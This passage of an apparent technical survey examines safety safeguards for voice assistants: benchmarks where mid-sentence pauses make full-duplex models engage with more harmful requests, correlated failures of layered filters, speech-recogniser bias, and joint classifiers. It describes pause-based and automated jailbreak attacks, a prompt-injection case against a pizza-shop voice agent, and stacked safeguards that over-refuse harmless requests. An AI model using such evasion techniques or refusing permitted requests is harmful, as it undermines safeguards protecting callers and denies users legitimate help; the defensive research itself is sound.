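If the opening ends at 3.0 seconds and a 1.5-second pause follows, the revealing words begin at 4.5 seconds, so a model that starts speaking at 4.1 seconds has responded prematurely. Any detected speech counts as a response, apparently including a brief "mm-hm".

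The **harmful engagement rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model engages with, and the **benign engagement rate** is the same share for benign ones. Engaging means accepting the request's aim and starting to help, or asking a question in order to proceed. The model doesn't have to finish the task, because models completed too few tasks in pilot runs for completion to be a useful measure. A high harmful engagement rate therefore shows that the model is willing to help, but not that the caller got anything dangerous.

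The table gives all three rates in percent.

| Model | Pause (seconds) | Premature response | Harmful engagement | Benign engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 0 | 0.0 | 60.2 | 99.0 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.5 | 33.2 | 59.2 | 96.9 |
| PersonaPlex | 1.0 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| PersonaPlex | 1.5 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 100.0 |
| Moshi | 0 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 61.2 |
| Moshi | 0.5 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 65.3 |
| Moshi | 1.0 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 60.2 |
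| Moshi | 1.5 | 35.7 | 42.9 | 59.2 |
| FLM-Audio | 0 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 72.4 |
| FLM-Audio | 0.5 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 78.6 |
| FLM-Audio | 1.0 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 39.8 |
| FLM-Audio | 1.5 | 96.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 76.5 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 79.6 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1.0 | 40.8 | 8.2 | 76.5 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1.5 | 41.8 | 12.2 | 80.6 |

Premature responses would have increased somewhat anyway, because a longer pause leaves more time in which a reply counts as premature. The models differ in how long they wait. A half-second pause was enough to trigger a response from PersonaPlex and Moshi, while FLM-Audio mostly waited through one-second pauses but spoke early in nearly every session with 1.5-second pauses.

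With the longest pause, PersonaPlex, Moshi and VoiceChat-11B engaged with more harmful requests than before and about as many benign ones. FLM-Audio engaged with fewer of both, and it stopped helping with almost half of the benign requests it used to help with. A developer who measured only harmful engagement would miss that loss and conclude that pauses make FLM-Audio safer.

VoiceChat-11B's result is the most worrying, although its rates are the lowest. It engaged with only three of the 98 harmful requests when there was no pause, so an ordinary safety test would have given it a good score, but it engaged with 12 when there was a pause of 1.5 seconds. PersonaPlex has a more basic problem, because it engaged with 59 even without a pause.

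The samples are small. If the sessions with and without a pause were independent, PersonaPlex's rise would be about two standard errors and Moshi's about 1.6. Chance is a less likely explanation because three models moved in the same direction.

The results don't establish that a model which has already said "Sure" carries on. At half a second, PersonaPlex spoke early in a third of sessions, but its harmful engagement didn't rise. At one second, FLM-Audio spoke early in only a tenth of sessions, yet its benign engagement had already halved from its level at half a second. Xiao and colleagues don't report engagement separately for the sessions in which the model spoke early, which would test the idea directly.

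### Moving the pause

A pause could also change a model's behaviour just by breaking up the request, regardless of what the model knows at that point. To test this, Xiao and colleagues chose 25 harmful requests whose aim becomes clear before the sentence ends, and put a 1.5-second pause either before or after the revealing words. The table shows harmful engagement in percent.

| Model | No pause | Pause before the reveal | Pause after the reveal |
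|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 52 | 80 | 60 |
| Moshi | 36 | 48 | 44 |
| FLM-Audio | 52 | 20 | 52 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 4 | 20 | 8 |

This control links the effect to missing information. For PersonaPlex, FLM-Audio and VoiceChat-11B, a pause had much less effect, or none, once the harmful aim was audible. Moshi's results hardly depend on where the pause falls. Each of the 25 requests accounts for four percentage points, so the two pause positions differ by one request for Moshi, three for VoiceChat-11B, five for PersonaPlex and eight for FLM-Audio.

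Xiao and colleagues also stress that premature responses stayed between 0 and 4% with the later pause, compared with 32 to 100% with the earlier one. That comparison is much less informative because, up to the revealing words, a recording with the later pause is identical to one with no pause, so the later pause could hardly have changed the rate.

The benchmark's pauses are also artificial. The synthesiser read each request as one fluent sentence, and the inserted gap is completely silent, whereas a hesitating caller might say "um" or draw out a word. Real pauses may cause fewer early replies. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pauses of 0.2 to 1.0 seconds inside sentences from recorded conversations. Moshi stayed silent through 90% of them, FLM-Audio through 98.5%, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live through all 200. Those pauses were shorter than the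 longest in LateIntent-Bench, and the test ignored speech of three words or fewer, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

LateIntent-Bench scores only the model's text output. The judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave each session a single label, which doesn't show how much a caller would have heard before a model changed course. When it scored the pilot sessions twice, its labels agreed 97.6% of the time, which measures its consistency but not its accuracy. No external filter was running to stop a reply that had started badly.

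### Dangers that call for an interruption

Callers can also mention a danger without asking for anything. If the pharmacy's caller says "I've had four already and I'm taking the rest now, and then I'll tidy up the kitchen, and", a filter on the assistant's speech has nothing to block, because the assistant is silent. A full-duplex model could in principle interrupt. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such models interrupt in practice.

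For *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics, each about 50 seconds long. They made ten versions of each, changing only one sentence. That sentence was, for example, neutral, a direct question to the model, a false statement or a description of an imminent dangerous action. They generated the audio with a speech synthesiser and shortened every gap between words to 0.12 seconds or less, so that the models would have few pauses to react to. One version instead had 1.5 seconds of silence after a neutral sentence.

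The table shows how often, in percent, each model started to say at least four words within four seconds of the sentence.

| Model | Neutral | Direct question | False claim | Hazard | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| PersonaPlex | 10 | 34 | 7 | 16 | 83 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 68 |

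Silence makes all five models more likely to speak, and a direct question has the same effect on Moshi and PersonaPlex. False claims and hazards make little difference, at most six percentage points, for PersonaPlex with hazards. Raon-SpeechChat's figures are high because it talks almost continuously.

To test whether a model came close to speaking even when it stayed silent, Peng and colleagues calculated the probability that Moshi and PersonaPlex would produce a word at each step. This is one minus the probability of the two filler tokens that occupy the text stream between words. In the two seconds after a direct question, the probability was higher than after a neutral sentence, by 0.13 for Moshi and 0.07 for PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it was lower than after a neutral sentence, by 0.03 and 0.02. Because this measures only the tendency to speak, Peng and colleagues leave open whether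 the models represented the claim as false in their activations, where a probe could find it.

Giving the model permission to interrupt made almost no difference. In one test, the speaker began by asking the model to break in immediately if anything was wrong or unsafe. The model then spoke in response to false claims and hazards about as often as it did to neutral sentences, with differences of at most three percentage points in either direction.

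Giving the models time to talk didn't produce many warnings either. With ten seconds of silence after the sentence, PersonaPlex spoke in nearly every trial. But only 4% of Moshi's replies to a hazard and 7% of PersonaPlex's contained a warning or a safer alternative. When the sentence was a false claim, 14% of Moshi's replies and 15% of PersonaPlex's challenged it. Most of the others continued the topic, and some accepted the claim.

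*DuplexAct* covers more models, including commercial ones. It has 4,691 test items for eight conversational skills, and it tests ten models on the part that includes interrupting. In its safety items, the user describes a household or driving hazard, such as typing an address into a navigation system while driving. An interruption counts if it is longer than three words and starts at least a second before the user's speech ends. A language model then judges whether the interruption identifies the risk and explains it or suggests what to do instead.

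Moshi interrupted in 92 of the 200 safety items and gave no useful warning in any of them. Its median interruption began 0.28 seconds before the reference point for stepping in, which means many of its interruptions came before the danger was clear. The four commercial models (GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime) interrupted a combined 13 times in about 800 trials, and none of those interruptions counted as a warning.

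These results may understate what the commercial models can do. Dong and colleagues cut the safety scripts at the earliest point where the hazard was identifiable, but an interruption had to start a second before the speech ended to count. If the models heard only the shortened versions, a model that waited for the evidence would fail. A few successful interruptions began after the reference point, so some recordings must have continued beyond it, but the models may not have had long to react. GPT-Realtime-2.1 is also turn-based by design and normally waits for the user to stop. None of the three studies tested GPT-Live.

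Together, the tests suggest that these models often respond to a pause by speaking before they have the information they need, and seldom speak up in response to dangerous content. Developers therefore can't rely on the model's own timing as a safeguard.

### What a filter would need

All three studies tested models without external filters, so the requirements below are an inference from how those models behaved.

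A filter would have to keep judging the request as it arrives and be able to label it "undecided". Until the filter decides, the system could let the assistant say "mm-hm" but hold back longer speech and any tool calls. This would do little harm when the caller is still in the middle of a sentence. But "How many of these tablets can I take?" may be the whole question, so the filter has to estimate whether the caller has finished in order to release the answer. That brings back the turn detector that full-duplex models were designed to remove, along with some of its delay.

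The filter would also need a rule for changing its verdict, whether from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe. "How do I kill" sounds alarming until the caller adds "a frozen program on my laptop". The streaming guard Kelp was trained not to return to "safe" after finding harm, which makes sense for a reply that already contains something dangerous. If the filter applied the same rule to unfinished requests, every harmless request with an alarming opening would stay flagged. The transcript can also change, so the system has to record which version of the text each verdict was based on. OpenAI similarly tells GPT-Live developers to record which transcript and request each check evaluated, and to discard late results for requests that the caller has since replaced.

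OpenAI already describes a design much like this for detecting answering machines. A second model receives a copy of the incoming audio and classifies the call as reaching a person or a machine. It can return an undecided result at first and change its classification as more audio arrives. The application holds back its message until there is enough evidence. A short "hello" could come from a person or begin a recorded greeting, so it is ambiguous in the same way as half a request. OpenAI presents the design for developers to evaluate and gives no results. Mistaking a person for a machine is also usually less serious than missing a dangerous request.

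Finally, the filter needs to be able to stop a reply midway without relying on the speech model to do it. In *DuplexAct*, the median time between a user starting to talk over a model and the model falling silent was 0.96 seconds for Moshi, 1.61 for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 5.20 for Raon-SpeechChat. Some of those models may have simply finished their answers. Moshi also started talking again during the interruption in about 29% of the cases where this could be measured. Muting the playback avoids both the delay and the restarts, as long as the mute stays on. OpenAI warns developers not to treat the acknowledgment of a corrective instruction as a signal to resume the sound.

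If the caller describes a danger while the assistant is silent, the system has to start speech instead of stopping it. Asking Moshi and PersonaPlex to interrupt had little effect, so a prepared message that the application plays directly looks more dependable than another instruction to the model. However, a message played by mistake would interrupt a caller who was, for example, only describing a film. OpenAI lists spoken safety messages among GPT-Live's responses but publishes no figures on how quickly they play or how often they play by mistake.

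## How the decisions of several filters combine

Most voice systems run several safeguards at once, and an unsafe reply reaches the caller only if all of them fail. In the pharmacy call, the input filter has to pass a dangerous question, the model has to answer it, and the output filter has to pass the answer. The combined miss rate is

M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

where m₁ is the share of unsafe items that the first layer misses, and each later m is the share that a layer misses among the items that every earlier layer let through.

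That last condition matters because developers usually test each filter on a full set of examples, including many that an earlier layer would have caught. Multiplying those separately measured rates gives the right answer only if the errors are independent, so that a miss by one filter doesn't make a miss by the next any more likely. For two filters that judge the same items and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both miss:

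M = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. If each filter misses 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Both filters miss | Second filter's miss rate on what the first let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second filter still catches almost half of the unsafe items the first one misses, but the system lets through more than five times as many unsafe items as multiplying their miss rates would predict.

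The correlation between two filters' misses can reach 1 only when both have the same miss rate. If one misses 10% of unsafe items and the other 30%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.51. At that value, the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection. A developer therefore needs to measure the joint miss rate directly, by running both filters on the same unsafe items and counting how many get past both.

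### How much misses overlap in practice

The clearest measurements come from written text. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. In one analysis, Llama Guard 3 judged the request and the reply in exchanges where both were harmful. It missed both in 25% of exchanges, only the request in 4%, and only the reply in 16%.

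Llama Guard 3 therefore missed 29% of the requests and 41% of the replies. If the misses were independent, 12% of the exchanges would get past both checks, less than half the actual figure. The implied correlation between the two kinds of miss is about 0.59. Part of it may come from the test's design, since the classifier could read the request while judging the reply.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger stack, also on text, with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that gives harmful answers fairly readily. They ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model with eight billion parameters, was so much stronger than the rest that they also tested the other six without it. The table shows how often the attack obtained a harmful answer with only those six in place.

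| Measurement or prediction | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 74% |
| Strongest of the six safeguards alone | 65% |
| Prediction from multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Prediction from counting requests that beat all six separately | 47% |
| All six together | 57% |

The multiplied figure is so low partly because each separate rate already includes the chance that the model itself will answer, so multiplying six rates counts that chance six times. A developer can easily make the same mistake with a speech-to-speech model by testing each filter with the model attached and then multiplying the results.

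The second prediction avoided this mistake but was still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that it erred in the same direction in every stack where the comparison was precise enough to show a difference. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

Adding the guard model changed the result far more than adding several weak layers. The guard model alone let through 3% of the attacks, and all seven safeguards together let through 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the guard model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, so a stack that depends on this one filter is also weak against that attack.

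The overlap arose mainly because some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was in place, rather than because the safeguards were similar. When the attack targeted each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a similar correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how readily the undefended model answered each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

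High correlation can also mean that neither filter blocks anything. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, two safeguards blocked none of the prompts, so their results matched perfectly. Ordinary callers don't optimise their wording against a filter, so none of these correlations applies directly to ordinary phone calls.

### What makes speech filters fail together

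Unlike text systems, speech systems can have overlap between filters because several may depend on one speech recogniser. Sharing a recogniser avoids repeating the transcription, which takes 180 to 220 milliseconds with a small version of Whisper, according to *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026). A text classifier adds only 50 to 100 milliseconds. But when filters share a transcript, a recognition error reaches all of them.

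Suppose the recogniser garbles the crucial word in 5% of dangerous requests, and two filters always miss those requests. On the remaining 95%, each filter misses about 5.3%, independently of the other. Each filter then misses 10% of all dangerous requests, and both miss the same request 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if all their errors were independent. Even if both filters were perfect on correct transcripts, the joint miss rate would only fall to 5%.

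An input filter and an output filter usually check different recordings, so a garbled word in the request need not affect both. The model's clear synthetic voice may also be easier to transcribe than a caller on a noisy line. The same error can still affect both filters if the recogniser mistranscribes a drug name or slang term that appears in both the question and the answer, or if the output filter also uses the request as context.

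Llama Guard 3's results suggest that using one text classifier on both input and output creates a similar problem. OpenAI used one this way on GPT-4o's transcripts, and the practice is common in commercial products. According to PolyAI's documentation, filters for its voice and chat agents check each caller's message and each reply for hate, sex, violence and self-harm. PolyAI warns that the self-harm filter can miss "I don't want to be here anymore" when a caller says it in a measured tone, and it relies on separate instructions to the model to catch such cases. Running the same filter on the reply would be a poor substitute for those instructions, since the reply may contain nothing alarming.

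Separate filter models can still miss the same dangers. The output guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* uses the same written policy as its companion input guard, and the prompts in its main training set come from the input guard's training data. The shared policy lets a developer compare the two verdicts under one set of rules, but both guards are likely to miss a danger that the policy or the prompts leave out.

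Combining classifiers that use different inputs seems to help more than adding a second classifier of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues combined an internal probe with an external classifier and stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe and the classifiers were all trained on similar data, so much of the benefit probably came from their different inputs. In speech, pairing a waveform filter with a transcript filter might provide similar variety, as long as the waveform filter doesn't just learn to judge the words.

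### Callers whom every layer handles badly

Average miss rates can hide a group of callers for whom every filter works poorly. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of unsafe requests from nine-tenths of callers and 55% from the other tenth. Each filter's average miss rate is 10%, and multiplying the averages suggests that 1% of unsafe requests get past both. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, the actual figure is about 3.3% overall and 30% for the poorly served callers.

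Speech recognition is much less accurate for some groups of speakers than for others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial recognisers got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when speakers said identical phrases.

Newer recognisers make fewer mistakes, but the gaps remain. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on about 43,000 recordings. This table shows the word error rate, in percent, for four of the models. The ethnicity comparison uses American speakers reading the same sentences, while the accent comparison uses a separate collection.

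| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group, though for Whisper-large-v3 the difference from white speakers was within the margin of error. Whisper-large-v3's main weakness was Indian-accented English, where about half of its errors were added words. In one recording, it transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". The 19.0% average is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9% to 44%, because the model invented long runs of text for a few recordings.

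The safety filter AudioGuard also uses Whisper-large-v3 as its speech recogniser, so the model's errors with Indian accents could affect the filter. Pauses may make such errors worse. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smaller Whisper model's error rate rose more than fourfold for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents.

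These figures measure transcription errors, not how often a filter misses dangerous speech. If errors fell evenly across words, a filter that relied on one crucial word in Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's transcripts would miss it about three times as often for Black callers as for white callers. A second recogniser could help with errors peculiar to the first, such as Whisper's invented phrases, but would be less likely to remove a weakness that all nine models share.

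The caller's language can also weaken a text-based system's input and output filters at the same time. On Tasawong and colleagues' set of general safety topics, guard models scored an average of 5.7 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, for both requests and replies. The score summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores throughout. PolyAI says it has trained and tested its filters in eight languages, none of which are among the seven Southeast Asian languages in this benchmark. It advises customers to test any language outside those eight thoroughly before using it.

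### How false alarms accumulate

If any filter can block a turn, every new filter gives the system another chance to block something harmless. A filter that wrongly fires on 1% of turns will interrupt about 26% of harmless 30-turn conversations, assuming its errors are independent from turn to turn:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

Two such filters with independent errors interrupt about 45%. If their false alarms are correlated at 0.5 within each turn, the figure falls to about 36%, because the filters often fire on the same turn. Keeping it below 5% with two independent filters would require each to fire wrongly on no more than about one turn in 1,200.

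A filter that misclassifies a voice once tends to misclassify it again. Errors therefore affect fewer conversations than these calculations suggest, but some callers may find the system almost unusable.

When filters are correlated, adding a second one therefore catches less additional unsafe speech, but it also wrongly blocks fewer additional safe turns. A developer can change this balance by blocking only when both filters flag a turn, rather than when either does. This table compares the two rules for filters that each miss 10% of unsafe turns and wrongly block 1% of safe ones.

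| Correlation | Either can block: missed | Either can block: false alarms | Both must agree: missed | Both must agree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

Other rules fall between these extremes. A system can average the filters' scores, as Anthropic's does for suspicious exchanges, or require particular combinations of voice and content, as AudioGuard does. It can also take a majority vote, but this can fail when filters make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 text models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Safety filtering is a different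 task, but voting has the same weakness there.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that guardrails involve an unavoidable trade-off among three problems: harmful content that gets through, useful content that the guardrail removes or degrades, and inconvenience from false alarms and delay. They hypothesize that reducing the first always increases at least one of the others. They tested commercial filters, small classifiers and general language models on text, one guardrail at a time.

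When Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned through each decision, its score on a set of disguised harmful requests rose from 0.778 to 0.895. However, its score on harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 0.963 to 0.821, and it took three to four times as long. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on those harmless requests but only 0.010 on one of the attack sets, so its high score on the harmless requests came partly from blocking very little.

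But the results also show that replacing a poor filter with a better one can improve everything the researchers measured. Enkrypt AI's filter scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets, which covered both attacks and harmless requests, and was about seven times faster. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells the filter, so an outside test would be useful. The trade-off is harder to avoid when a developer changes the threshold of an existing filter. It also applies to adding a filter that can only block, because that filter can't undo a false alarm.

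Real stacks can refuse more harmless requests than this arithmetic suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. When they ran each safeguard alone, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the requests. Running all seven together caused 83 refusals, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused. The combined effect of two safeguards that changed how the model generated its answer created new refusals. One added a cautionary instruction, and the other combined answers to several altered copies of the request. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests designed to provoke false refusals, the system with all seven safeguards answered only two.

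### How one layer changes the next layer's job

An input filter also changes the mix of cases that reach the output filter. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, and the filter caught 90% of them while blocking 2% of the safe ones. Five unsafe requests and 9,751 safe ones would reach the model. If the model answered them all, an output filter with the same error rates would raise about 195 false alarms.

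If the output filter's misses were independent of the input filter's, it would catch four or five of the unsafe replies. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch about two. In either case, around 98% or more of its alarms would be false. A developer looking only at the alarm log might remove the output filter, even though it was catching a large share of the remaining unsafe replies.

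The output filter is also the only one that can catch a harmful reply to a harmless request, since an input filter would correctly pass the request. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) analyzed 1,250 written exchanges and found that replies were mostly less severe than the requests, but a small share were more severe. Sometimes the model added harmful material that the user had not asked for.

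Current guards may be weak at judging exchanges that pair a safe request with a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3 misjudged more than 99% of such exchanges in a benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues. The labels probably account for some of these errors. The benchmark counts culturally sensitive requests as safe but sensitive replies as harmful, so many of the pairs may be borderline.

One layer's safeguard can trigger another by mistake. Red Hat's *Configure input guardrails for an OpenShift AI voice agent* (2026) describes a cascaded voice agent for a demonstration pizza shop. After a user talked the agent into selling a pizza for one dollar, the developer added an instruction telling the model to disregard messages such as "ignore previous instructions". The prompt-injection filter then flagged the instruction itself because it contained the phrase the filter was meant to detect. Another filter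 classified the pizza menu as "mild gibberish". The developer solved the first problem by sending only the customer's latest message to the input filter, and the second by removing the gibberish check from most replies. The first fix reduces false alarms, but the filter no longer receives earlier turns that might clarify an ambiguous message.

A spoken refusal can cause the same kind of error because it can repeat the words that make the request dangerous. If the pharmacy's model says "I can't tell you how many sleeping tablets would be fatal, but I can connect you with someone now", an output filter that reacts to those words would block a good answer. In the pizza shop, the caller would then hear "Unsuitable content detected, please rephrase your message", which would be a much worse reply for someone at risk.

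The opposite error occurs when a dangerous reply is too short to interpret without the request. "Yes, that would be enough" could refer to paint for a bedroom or tablets for an overdose, and an output filter that doesn't receive the request can't tell which.

Tasawong and colleagues measured both effects by hiding the request from Llama Guard 3 while it judged the reply. This removed a few false alarms but caused many more misses. When the request was harmful and the reply was safe, the share of cases in which the model labelled both harmful fell from 4% to 1%. When both were harmful, the share in which it caught the request but missed the reply rose from 16% to 26%.

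### Judging the request and reply together

A developer can avoid some of these problems with a joint filter, which reads the request and the reply as one exchange. The most detailed comparison of joint and separate filters comes from Anthropic's work on text models. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for requests and another for replies, both trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

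Cunningham and colleagues compared a version of that design with a single exchange classifier. The exchange classifier checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of text as the model writes it, together with the request and everything written so far. They then built versions that needed less compute by using a fast first check to select which exchanges needed further checking. The final version is the probe-based system described earlier.

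The table shows each system's compute use relative to the separate filters, the number of serious weaknesses hired testers found per million attempts, and the share of real queries the system refused. A weakness counted as serious if a single method got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Queries refused |
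|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a fast first check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved both kinds of error but used 50% more computation. Testers found 13 weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the separate filters and two in about 226,000 on the exchange classifier, but this is thin evidence that the exchange classifier has fewer. If both systems were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in four. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the older system did, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

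The final system outperformed the separate filters on all three measures, which seems inconsistent with a strict reading of the no-free-lunch hypothesis. There was still a trade-off between the last two designs, because the probe reduced compute and weaknesses but slightly increased refusals. The final system refused 0.05% of queries. If its refusals were independent, it would refuse at least one query in about 1.5% of 30-query conversations, compared with 26% in the earlier example.

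A joint filter can still take the shortcut mentioned earlier and judge only the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* measured this with pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request. After its first stage of training, the guard classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. It often flagged refusals as well as harmful answers because it was judging the request.

An output filter with this fault largely repeats the input filter's decision. It will catch few of the requests the input filter missed, and it may block safe answers to requests that the input filter was right to allow.

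In their first attempt at a repair, the developers relabelled about 19,000 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They trained the final version on matched pairs. About half of the unsafe replies in these pairs began harmlessly, compared with about 2% in the first stage. Across six benchmarks, the guard's average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

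Neither Anthropic's system nor HaloGuard has been through a comparable test on speech. In a call, a joint filter would depend on two transcripts, and an error in the caller's words could change its verdict on an accurately transcribed reply. If the recogniser had turned the tablets into paint, "Yes, that would be enough" would look safe. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier can run alongside an output-only filter. A voice system would then have one check that uses the context and another that doesn't depend on transcribing the caller correctly, although the output-only filter would also miss the danger in this reply.

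## How a whole voice system is tested

The calculations in the previous section predict how filters combine. To find out what callers hear, a developer has to run complete calls with every safeguard switched on and record the system's audio output.

### What the test has to record

Suppose the pharmacy runs n test calls in which someone tries to get an unsafe answer. For each call, the tester needs to know whether the caller heard any unsafe speech, and how much. If uᵢ is the number of seconds of unsafe speech that played in call i, then

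exposure rate = (number of calls with uᵢ > 0) / n

The average of uᵢ over the exposed calls can change independently of the exposure rate. A filter that cuts speech off during playback may leave the exposure rate almost unchanged while reducing the amount heard from twelve seconds to two. How much that helps depends on the content, since two seconds is long enough to name a fatal dose but too short to explain how to build a weapon.

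The tester has to take these measurements at the caller's end, because the server's record can include speech that the device never played.

The test also needs harmless calls, and for each one the tester records whether the caller got what they called for. Counting only refusals would miss calls that failed because a filter hung up or kept asking the caller to rephrase until they gave up. The tester needs to count cut-offs per conversation as well as per turn, because one mistaken cut-off can end a call that had gone well until then.

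The usual measure of delay is time to first audio. Amazon's 2025 technical report on the speech-to-speech model Nova Sonic defines this as the time from the end of the user's spoken query to the first byte of the reply. It includes the wait while the system decides that the user has finished, so it can be much longer than a developer's figure for the model. In March 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average of 1.18 seconds for GPT-4o through the Realtime API, compared with OpenAI's figure of 320 milliseconds.

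A system can also have a short time to first audio while the caller is still waiting for an answer. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 can begin with a phrase such as "let me check that", which would count as the first audio even if a filter was still holding back the answer. A safety test should therefore also record the time to the first useful word and any pauses within the reply. To find how much of the delay comes from the safeguards, the tester has to repeat the calls without them.

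Few published tests measure any of this, because most examine only part of a system. Some researchers give one filter a set of labelled clips, as Kang and colleagues did with AudioSafetyBench. Others send requests to a model with no filters around it. LateIntent-Bench's engagement rates, for example, measure how often such models engage with requests, judged from their text. Only a test of the full product, through the app or phone line that customers use, can measure what a caller hears.

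### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes the safeguards around a voice model in more detail than the company's 2026 card for GPT-Live. It covers both training and external filters.

| Risk | Training | Filter | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in an unapproved voice | Examples in the approved voices | Classifier that checks the output audio during generation | Precision and recall |
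| Harmful content | Refusals | Text moderation on transcripts of both sides | Unsafe answers and over-refusals |
| Erotic or violent speech | None listed | Text moderation on the user's transcript | None |
| Copyrighted content, including music | Refusals | Adapted text filters and a filter that blocks music in the output | None |
| Identifying a person by voice | Refusals | None listed | Accuracy |
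| Guessing traits such as intelligence or accent | Refusals and hedged answers | None listed | Accuracy |

During the limited early release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing at all. Text moderation blocked output only in certain high-severity categories, so other harmful content could reach the user even if the classifier recognised it.

To test GPT-4o's refusals, OpenAI used Voice Engine, its own speech synthesiser, to read the prompts from its existing text tests aloud. A text classifier then scored a transcript of the model's answer. This let the company reuse years of datasets and scoring tools. OpenAI scored the sound itself only where a transcript would be useless, as in the tests for voice cloning.

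The card contains two sets of results from this method. The table shows the share of responses that passed each test.

| Results | Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Main text | Not over-refusing | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Appendix | Not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Appendix | Not over-refusing | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Both sets of results support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals learned in text carried over to speech, but 7% of the model's spoken answers were unsafe in the main text, while the figure in the appendix rounds to zero. OpenAI describes the method in almost the same words in both places and doesn't explain the difference, which could come from different prompts or different versions of the model.

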